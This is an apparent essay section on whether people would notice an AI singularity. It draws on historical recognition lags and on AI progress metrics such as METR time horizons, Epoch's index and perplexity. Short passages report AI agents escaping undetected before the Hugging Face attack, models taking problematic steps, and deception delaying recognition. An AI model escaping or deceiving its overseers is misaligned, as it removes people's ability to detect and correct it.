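In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) proposed that people had already lived through a singularity without calling it one. He identified it as the industrial revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", which ended in 1918, and found all the usual signs of a singularity in it. Technology had grown exponentially, in ways that even geniuses failed to forecast. Human life had changed profoundly, old limits of distance and time had disappeared, and people had embraced a fusion with machines. Markets and bureaucracies were vast, inhuman systems for processing information, which kept expanding and operated without regard for people.

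Shalizi called this a "semi-crank pet notion", but the economist Brad DeLong took it up in his own account of the period. DeLong divides the history since 1750 into two stages, ending in 1870 and 2010. His second stage ends more than ninety years after Shalizi's singularity. Even with hindsight, then, people who find the comparison useful may choose very different dates for the same events.

Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, replied to Shalizi on his own blog at The New Atlantis. He argued that if a singularity could happen without people noticing, or if people could debate whether it had happened, it could not be the one its "worshippers" hope for. "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all," he wrote, using the theological word for the end of history.

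Jacobs is right about people who hope to live forever in a machine, because they will notice if it doesn't happen. As a general rule, though, his reply settles the matter by definition. If a singularity must be beyond debate, then nothing counts as one while even one person disputes it. The rule also doesn't help anyone worried about danger, since people can lose their jobs or lose control whether or not they agree on what to call the change.

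Shalizi's case has a different weakness. His checklist fits the sense of "singularity" that concerns prediction, but industrialisation involved no machine that designed better machines by itself, and its growth was not heading for infinity at a finite date. Shalizi says his markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent in the way people are. So he shows that an enormous change can happen without being called a singularity, but not that an intelligence explosion could. Finding out how much people noticed while industrialisation was under way would take historical evidence.

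### Smoke and fire alarms

One person might recognise the change and still be unable to get others to agree. In October 2017 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that this would happen with AGI. His argument begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students complete questionnaires while the room gradually filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

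In Yudkowsky's explanation, people don't want to look frightened, so each tries to appear calm while checking how the others react, and everyone sees only calm faces. On his account, a fire alarm solves this by creating common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows about the alarm and knows that everybody else knows. The alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable. He predicted that no development short of a working AGI would do the same for AI, because people could always argue about what the signs meant.

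Yudkowsky points out that even inventors have misjudged how close they were to succeeding. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also argues that the timing of a breakthrough depends on the people who know most, so everyone else will usually think it further off than it is. But he says Fermi knew what was coming three months before his reactor worked, because by then he was following all the relevant work and could see how to do it. A few people at the centre may therefore know beforehand, but the public has no way to tell them from the enthusiasts and sceptics who are guessing.

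Experts' confidence may also have little basis. At a conference where most of a panel of leading researchers agreed that AGI was far away, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One of their examples was scoring 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences with ambiguous pronouns that require common sense to understand. The best result at the time was between 50 and 60 per cent. Within months a paper reported about 70, still below the level they had named.

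Katja Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, replied that people rarely wait for alarms of this kind, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She thinks concern usually builds through conversation. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, somebody goes to look, and each step makes the next less embarrassing. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it.

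Her examples are risks that people acted on without a single decisive moment. Small groups of scientists were already worried about the ozone layer when the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976 that the evidence was strong. National bans on some uses of the chemicals responsible followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, made by joining genes from different organisms, also began with a few biologists and led to a major conference at Asilomar in California, despite opposition from colleagues until the end.

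Grace also reports that students who stayed in the room said afterwards that they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. They took it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said that they had paid little attention to the others. If they were telling the truth, being among calm people had changed what they believed as well as what they were willing to do, which makes the experiment more troubling as a model of recognition. Grace adds that a group might sometimes be right to stay calm, because it has more observations to go on than one person has.

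Events since 2017 partly support both Yudkowsky's account and Grace's. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that AI has achieved many of the things people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and creating art, but most people took none of them as an alarm. Yudkowsky expected this. He also expected fear of embarrassment to persist almost until the end, yet by 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were announcing a singularity on podcasts. Grace's account of gradually rising concern fits these announcements better. Nine days after Altman's podcast, van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reported that two South African experts agreed on the test for a singularity but disagreed about whether one had begun.

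Grace's most useful point is that fire alarms are human inventions. Somebody decides how much smoke should set one off, and somebody else writes the rule that everyone must leave. Neither person looks frightened, because they do this before there is a fire. Yudkowsky concluded that no event would convince everyone by itself. A rule agreed in advance can work without convincing everyone, since people can follow it while still arguing about the evidence.

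### Rising standards

People's standards change as AI improves. Seth told Live Science that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, has been a "moving benchmark" because "what it takes to convince us changes". Altman says people quickly go from being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* criticises commentators for quietly changing their criteria and doubts that anyone could defend a particular threshold on such a steep but continuous curve.

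It can be reasonable to ask for a harder test after an AI passes one. As Yudkowsky points out, the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Before 1997, some people thought a computer would need something close to general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue did it with techniques that hardly applied to anything else, which mainly showed that chess could be played at that level without general intelligence. People who then asked for a harder test were learning from the result. Sceptics become unreasonable only if they respond this way to every success, whatever method the AI used. Yudkowsky thought Go was different because AlphaGo, the program that mastered it, used more general methods.

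A separate problem is that people forget how things used to be. The Computer History Museum's *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* illustrates what conservationists call "shifting baselines" with a young fisherwoman who doesn't realise how poor her catch is compared with past catches, because she has known nothing else. Similarly, people who grew up with a technology don't think of it as remarkable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, suspects that much of the apparent adjustment to AI is inattention, because busy people adopt a few easy uses and don't notice how much more the systems can do.

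Habituation could hide how advanced AI has become without hiding its acceleration. Suppose AI impresses people only when it becomes twice as good as it was the last time it impressed them. If AI doubles every year, they will be impressed once a year for as long as the growth continues, and they will have no sense of how far it has come. If growth is hyperbolic, the intervals between impressive events will shrink from twelve months to six and then to three, which people could notice. Habituation would hide this acceleration only if the multiple needed to impress people also kept growing.

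The crowded news of late November 2026 might be a sign of such shortening. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists events from a six-day period. Besides the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI published rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart, and a historian using an OpenAI model took 22 minutes to identify the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. Bauschard writes that any one of these would have led the news a few years ago, but now they "competed for the same news cycle". However, a single busy week could be a coincidence, and he chose the examples after they had happened. A proper count would need a rule for which events qualify and a record going back years.

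Writing the standard down before the result is known addresses both learning and forgetting. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking researchers what their personal fire alarm would be, and another suggested also asking how much warning it would give. A fixed standard may still be arbitrary, as Antikythera objects, but people can tell whether an arbitrary standard has been met, as they can with a voting age.

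### Relying on AI to understand AI

The last obstacle is that observers increasingly use AI to find out what is going on. Altman wrote in 2025 that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day for increasingly important tasks. According to *Is This the Singularity?*, Anthropic's models wrote 80 per cent of its new code in May 2026. The same essay cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. People could hardly read that many records closely without software to sort them, and another AI model is the best software for that.

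Relying on AI models for information could delay recognition even if no AI tried to deceive anyone. If journalists, officials and researchers all ask the same few models whether progress has sped up, their answers may agree because the models share an error, so ten such answers would be little better evidence than one. A model whose training data ended a year earlier might also describe conditions that no longer held, a serious fault if the situation changed every month. And if AI did the research as well as the explaining, people might have no independent way to judge how important a discovery was.

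Deception would make recognition harder, and it is the one case in which Vinge thought a singularity might be hard to see. Agents can already escape notice for a time. *Is This the Singularity?* reports that nobody detected the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. Investigators found out afterwards, so detection was only delayed, and the agents were not trying to hide a singularity.

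AI can also make recognition faster. A model can go through more papers, company records and statistics than any team of people, and might detect that doubling times are getting shorter before they do. A small, well-understood program can verify a formal proof without relying on the system that found it, but a model's conclusion that the pace of science has changed is much harder to check. Observers who want to judge this for themselves will need measurements they can repeat without the model's help.

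## How late earlier transitions were recognised

Historians know a good deal about what people noticed during the industrial revolution, which Cosma Shalizi regards as an unrecognised singularity. They also know when economists noticed several later changes. For each change, one can estimate the recognition lag, the time from its start until qualified observers agree that it has started. The lags range from four months to more than a century. The longer estimates are rough, because historians chose the starting dates in hindsight and observers rarely reach agreement on a particular day.

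### The industrial revolution

Historians usually date the start of Britain's industrialisation to about 1760. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the next sixty years, did not notice it happening. The historian E. A. Wrigley writes in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that all three dismissed the possibility of such a change. In his view, an ordinary person in the 1790s knew about the revolution in France but would have been astonished to hear that another was under way in Britain.

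The three economists argued that growth would stop because production needs labour, capital and land, and only the first two can grow. In the eighteenth century land supplied most raw materials as well as food. More cloth required more pasture for sheep, and more iron required more woodland, because smelters burned charcoal. A growing economy therefore had to use poorer land or work its existing land harder. Either way, each extra worker and each extra pound of capital would produce less, so profits and wages would fall until growth stopped. Better techniques could delay this but not prevent it, and Ricardo thought "the laws of nature" made the result permanent. Some historians of economics, however, think all three men regarded the end of growth as remote.

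The argument holds for an economy that runs on plants and muscle, but England was already moving to coal. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, Wrigley estimates that coal supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in the first decade of the eighteenth century, about 60 per cent in the 1750s and nearly 80 per cent in the first decade of the nineteenth. Until engineers developed an effective steam engine, coal could provide only heat, and people and animals still did most of the mechanical work. But by 1817, when Ricardo published his *Principles*, industry had long been escaping the limits of the land. He had no such figures, since historians have compiled them only recently, and his theory gave him no reason to look for any.

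People noticed parts of the Industrial Revolution as it happened. According to the Open University, public discussion in the 1780s showed a fascination with the new cotton mills, their machinery and the steep rise in cotton exports. Writers may have understood more of the change than economists did. Between 1811 and 1818, Robert Southey and Robert Owen clearly stated the idea of a new social order based on industry, according to the critic Raymond Williams, quoted by the history site Brewminate. Williams also found the idea implicit in William Blake's work from the early 1790s.

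The French economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui wrote of a *révolution industrielle* in 1837. Engels used the same term in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845, and wrote that the historical importance of the change was "only now beginning to be recognised". Arnold Toynbee's Oxford lectures of the early 1880s, published posthumously in 1884, established the name among English historians. Counting from about 1760, the lag was about 85 years if agreement began with Engels, and about 120 if it began with Toynbee.

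Historians still disagree about the date of the Industrial Revolution. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published influential estimates of British growth in 1962. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley recalculated them and found much slower growth in the decades around 1800, largely because they gave less weight to cotton, which had grown exceptionally fast. Estimates for the mid-nineteenth century have hardly changed, so slower growth implies a much larger economy in 1750, as Wrigley points out in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*. For example, an economy that grew by 2 per cent a year for the century before 1850 would have started at 14 per cent of its 1850 size, compared with 37 per cent if it had grown by 1 per cent a year.

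If the lower estimates are right, the break in the late eighteenth century was smaller and more of the growth came earlier. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson have objected that this view underplays how radical the changes were. Wrigley sees no wide consensus on the Industrial Revolution's definition, origins or chronology. Better figures have not produced an agreed starting date, so a singularity may also be hard to date precisely in hindsight.

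### Electricity and computers

Economists often cite electricity as a technology whose importance took decades to show. Most of that delay occurred because the gains themselves came late, not because people were slow to recognise them. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990), used electricity to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Edison's company had opened generating stations in New York and London in 1881. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) reports that by the turn of the century, 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 was about as far in time from Edison's first stations as his readers were from Intel's first memory chips and microprocessor.

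The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes a steam-powered factory as having one massive engine that turned a steel shaft running the length of the building. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shaft. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Factories could then be light, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could stop without shutting down the rest. But few owners would scrap a steam-age plant that still worked.

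*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traces the surge in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, when factories reorganised around electric power. The share of factory power that came from electricity rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to the labour and capital used) had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. Higher wages also contributed. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to reorganise.

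Electricity had not yet transformed factory productivity in 1910, so the delay in recognising the change should be counted from 1919, when the gain arrived. David and Wright quote the economist Solomon Fabricant, who wrote in 1961 that productivity had changed trend after the First World War and that there was "little question about it". The delay was therefore at most 42 years, and may have been shorter, since Harry Jerome's surveys of manufacturing described the rearranged factories and their savings in 1934.

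The economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists now date the acceleration in American labour productivity, or output per hour, to about 1995, eight years after he wrote, so he was not simply slow to notice it.

The statistics did understate growth, however. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares successive estimates of average annual productivity growth between 1989 and 1995. In September 1996 the official figure was 0.89 per cent. By February 2000 it was 1.40 per cent, partly because statisticians had begun to count software spending as investment, and by June 2026 it was 1.51 per cent.

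US productivity growth accelerated in the mid-1990s, but forecasters took about five years to accept it. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the long-run forecasts that economists published each winter. In 1995 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, forecast productivity growth of 1.2 per cent a year. Its forecast was 1.3 per cent in 1999 and 2.0 per cent in 2000. The average forecast in a survey of private forecasters was 1.6 per cent in 1995, 1.7 per cent in 1999 and 2.4 per cent in 2000. Economists had been about as slow to recognise the size of the productivity slowdown of the early 1970s.

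They had a good reason for caution. Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that the typical variation was about as large as the shifts economists were trying to detect. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduced the forecasts very well:

new estimate of the trend = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

λ is the share of each surprise that a forecaster treats as permanent, and the main estimate of it was 0.115 for annual data. If the true trend jumps from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent and growth does not otherwise vary, a forecaster using this value raises their estimate of the trend to about 1.6 per cent after one year and 1.96 per cent after five. The estimate passes 2 per cent, half of the full adjustment, only in the sixth year. A larger λ would shorten the lag, but forecasters would then more often mistake a good year for a change in trend.

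Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, recognised the gains from information technology about four years before most forecasters. In 1996 he argued that the gains were real but not yet visible in the official data, and he used this to support delaying interest-rate increases. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) follows the discussion through transcripts of the bank's rate-setting meetings. Policymakers first formed their impressions from anecdotes about individual firms. Greenspan then came to distrust the data and the forecasts, and revised figures eventually supported him. The 2001 recession removed the remaining doubt, because productivity growth rose when past experience suggested it should fall. Greenspan was right, but somebody who trusted anecdotes over statistics during an ordinary boom would have been wrong.

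### Recessions

Delays in recognition are best documented for recessions. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when recessions begin and end. It defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee identifies the month of the peak, after which the decline begins, and the month of the trough, when it ends. It does this by examining employment, personal income, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, without giving any of them a fixed weight.

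NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists every announcement since the committee's creation in 1978. The committee announced six peaks an average of about 7 months after they occurred, with a range of 4 to 12 months, and six troughs an average of about 15 months after, with a range of 8 to 21 months.

The committee took longer to announce the December 2007 peak than any other. It did so on 1 December 2008, eleven weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) shows why the case was difficult. The number of people on payrolls had fallen every month since the peak. But gross domestic product (GDP), measured by what the economy produced, had fallen slightly at the end of 2007, risen in the first two quarters of 2008 and fallen again only in the third. Measured by incomes, output had already peaked in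 the third quarter of 2007.

The shortest delay was for the recession that began in February 2020, which the committee announced on 8 June. The committee could not yet know how long the decline would last, but employment and production had fallen so sharply and widely that it would call the decline a recession even if it proved brief (NBER, 2020). The recession had already ended in April. The recession that began in 1990 had also ended before the committee announced its start.

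The committee deliberately waits, to be sure that a turning point exists and to give statistical agencies time to revise their data. It has never had to change a date it announced. Jeffrey Frankel, who was a member in 2008, writes that its priority is "not to be the fastest, but to be definitive", because many others already try to assess recessions while they happen.

The committee takes longer to identify troughs than peaks. After an apparent trough, it has to judge whether activity has recovered enough that any further fall would count as a separate recession. Anyone trying to identify a singularity would have a similar problem, because an acceleration in technology that soon faded would not count.

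### The lags compared

| Change | Start | Agreement | Lag | Was it still under way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | About 1760 | 1845 (Engels) to early 1880s (Toynbee) | About 85 to 120 years | Yes, growth was still speeding up in 1845 |
| Surge in US factory productivity | 1919 | 1961 at the latest | Up to 42 years | No, the surge of the 1920s was long over |
| US productivity slowdown | Early 1970s | Late 1970s | About 5 years | Yes, until about 1995 |
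| US productivity acceleration | About 1995 | 2000 | About 5 years | Yes |
| Recession of 2007–2009 | December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 months | Yes, for another six months |
| Recession of 2020 | February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 months | No, it had ended in April |

The table includes only changes that turned out to be real. It omits new eras that people announced but that never came, so readers cannot use it to estimate how often an early announcement would be wrong.

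### Whether the lag would be shorter for AI

Better data should shorten the lag in recognising a transition. The lag has fallen from decades in Ricardo's time, when there were no national accounts, to months for the NBER committee, which has monthly figures. But economists in the 1990s still took five years, even with data that were good by historical standards, partly because the national accounts did not treat software as investment. AI researchers can test a new model within days of its release, but frequent testing will shorten the lag only if the tests measure the right thing.

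A singularity should also be easier to recognise because the hypothesis has had a name for decades. Ricardo's theory ruled out lasting growth, whereas many people in 2026 are looking for an intelligence explosion. The history of computers suggests that this advantage is modest. David published his comparison with the dynamo in 1990, but most forecasters did not raise their estimates until 2000. In July 1999 David and Wright were still writing about signs of a "future phase" of faster productivity growth, about four years after economists now think the acceleration began. People who expect a change are also more likely to identify one mistakenly.

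Adoption is slower outside the AI companies, and organisations there may have to change as thoroughly as factories did in the 1920s before they see productivity gains. Pethokoukis adapted Solow's remark to AI in January 2023, and the statistics may have changed since. A government that relied on productivity figures would have to wait for businesses to reorganise and then for economists to agree that the trend had changed.

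The faster the change, the less time remains once it is recognised. In a ten-year takeoff, a five-year lag would use up half the time available. On the 24-month hyperbolic path described earlier, a twelve-month lag would leave one year, and with a five-year lag recognition would come three years after the path had ended. More frequent data could partly shorten the lag. If quarterly productivity figures were as informative as annual ones, forecasts made with the rule above would move halfway to the new trend in about 17 months instead of nearly six years.

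The size of a change also affects how soon people recognise it. The NBER committee normally gives little weight to weekly claims for unemployment benefit, because they are less reliable than the monthly employment figures. In late March 2020, claims rose to such unprecedented levels that nobody needed a refined method to interpret them. Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion by 27 March, ten weeks before the committee declared a recession. A takeoff that affected the economy as suddenly would be equally hard to miss. One that began by raising productivity growth by a percentage point would look much like the late 1990s, and forecasters might again take years to agree that it had started.

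## Measuring how fast AI is improving

AI ability has no natural unit, whereas economists who disagreed about the productivity trend in the 1990s could at least measure productivity in output per hour. Researchers have tried combining many test scores, timing people on the tasks that AI can do, measuring the computation needed to reach a given score, and checking how well models predict text. To show a change of pace, a measure has to cover several years, and a step near the top of its scale has to represent as much improvement as a step near the bottom.

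### The capability index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI. Most are useful for only a few years, because early models fail almost everything and later ones pass almost everything. A capability index joins many benchmarks into one longer scale. The best-known index comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

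Few models have taken every test, so Epoch can't simply average the results. It uses item response theory, a statistical method developed for human exams, which gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values, for all models and tests together, that best reproduce the scores people have recorded.

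Suppose s is 1 and three tests have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2. A model with an ability of 0 would score 88, 50 and 12 per cent. If a newer model takes only the two harder tests and scores 88 and 50 per cent, its ability must be 2, and it would score about 98 per cent on the easy test. Models from different years can therefore share a scale without taking the same tests, as long as other models link the tests.

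On any one test, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, wherever on the scale it falls. Equal gains may still differ in importance or in the effort they take. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by giving chosen models fixed scores, including 130 for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In November 2025 Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its index, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that Epoch puts growth since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025 (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). The uncertainty in Gemini's score therefore equals about half a year's progress, so no single model's score can show that the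 pace has changed.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which uses the same statistical method but adds internal tests, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne. Todd could not find a clear explanation of how the two versions differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while difficult mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's scale. The two versions can give different results. On Anthropic's chart, its model Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, but when outsiders converted its score to Epoch's scale, it was roughly on trend. Todd had also heard that a scaling mistake had made Anthropic's figures slightly too high.

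### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model by its "time horizon", which is the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure with their METR colleagues.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, with broadly the same instructions and tools as the professionals. Software grades the attempts, and reviewers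 look for cheating.

METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50 per cent and one hour at 80 per cent. Those two points imply a very shallow curve, with b about 0.53. It predicts success on 85 per cent of half-hour tasks and 40 per cent of 30-hour tasks. If a later model with the same steepness raised that 40 per cent to 50 per cent, its horizon would more than double, to 30 hours. A modest rise in the success rate can therefore look like a much larger improvement.

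The shallow curve also makes the estimates imprecise. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the same note, METR explains that the horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. It is commonly mistaken for how long an AI can work alone, but AI usually finishes the tasks much faster than people do.

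Time horizons have grown from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about five minutes for GPT-4 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Estimates of the doubling time shortened as newer models arrived. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated separate rates for 2024 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons* reported still faster rates after METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026.

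| Source | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| *METR Time Horizons*, 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 8 times |
| *METR Time Horizons*, 2026 | 2025 only | 3 months | 16 times |

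The last two rows reflect different tasks as well as newer models, and METR acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on its choice of tasks.

A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved steadily would seem to speed up between 2 and 30 minutes and slow down afterwards. This can't explain the short doubling times of 2025, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

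### When models outgrow the longest tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Once the model passes most of the longest tasks, the 50 per cent point lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the formula used and a few results. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's measured horizon considerably. A company could gain those successes by training on similar tasks, even without trying to influence METR's chart.

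METR's task set, as revised in January 2026, had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Todd had used Anthropic's index to guess that Mythos would reach about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's set took 30.

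Longer tasks are expensive to add. To time three people on a 200-hour task, METR would have to pay for 15 weeks of full-time expert work, and some of the experts might fail. METR published its latest evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

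### Computation needed for the same score

A company can improve its models by using more computation or by using it more efficiently. Compute efficiency measures how much less computation developers need each year to train a model to the same score. It is directly relevant to Good's mechanism because an AI researcher can write a better algorithm today but would need a new factory to make more chips.

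Epoch combines its index with estimates of the computation used to train each model, then estimates statistically how much of the progress came from more computation and how much from better software. As an invented example, suppose that among models from the same year, four times as much computation adds 5 points to the score. The leading companies use four times as much computation every year, and their best scores rise by 12 points a year. More computation accounts for 5 of those points, and better software for the other 7. To gain 7 points from computation alone, the companies would have needed 4^(7/5), or about seven, times as much, so software becomes about seven times as efficient each year.

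Actual estimates are lower. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that computation grows by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, and that effective compute, which also counts efficiency gains, grows by a factor of about 10. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an efficiency gain of 2.5 to 3.3 times a year. A score that took 100 units of computation to reach one year would take 30 to 40 the next.

The calculation is uncertain because computation and software have improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Companies also rarely publish how much computation they use. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many had taken far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anyone who had assumed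 a larger figure would have underestimated Anthropic's efficiency. Training figures also leave out the extra computation a model uses each time it reasons at length before answering.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then use methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks successfully. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining. Researchers take text that the model has not seen and check what probability, p, it gives to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next:

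log-perplexity = the average of −ln p

This quantity is also known as pretraining loss. Lower values are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published scores for how well the company's models predicted its own internal code, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token.

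Pachocki argued that ordinary benchmarks become obsolete, whereas OpenAI had used perplexity for years and new abilities had kept appearing as it fell. Perplexity can also be compared over time, no matter how much of the research AI has done. He expected further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70 but did not know what they would be, so perplexity can show that models are improving but not what they will be able to do. He proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

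Scores from different companies are hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and averages 0.9 per token, while another splits it into 90 and averages 1.0. Both total 90, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second has the worse score. Microsoft avoided this by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokens, and reported 0.819. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI's own curve may not account for a change of token system between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

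Perplexity also has an unknown minimum, because some of what people write is unpredictable. If the minimum for OpenAI's text were 0.6, a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.4, the same drop would remove only a quarter. As models approach the minimum, the curve will flatten even if their abilities are growing as fast as before. Pachocki acknowledges this and the difficulty of comparing companies.

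He also acknowledges that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) bases his main objection on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. IT之家 reproduces his comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's version of the capability index.

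| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

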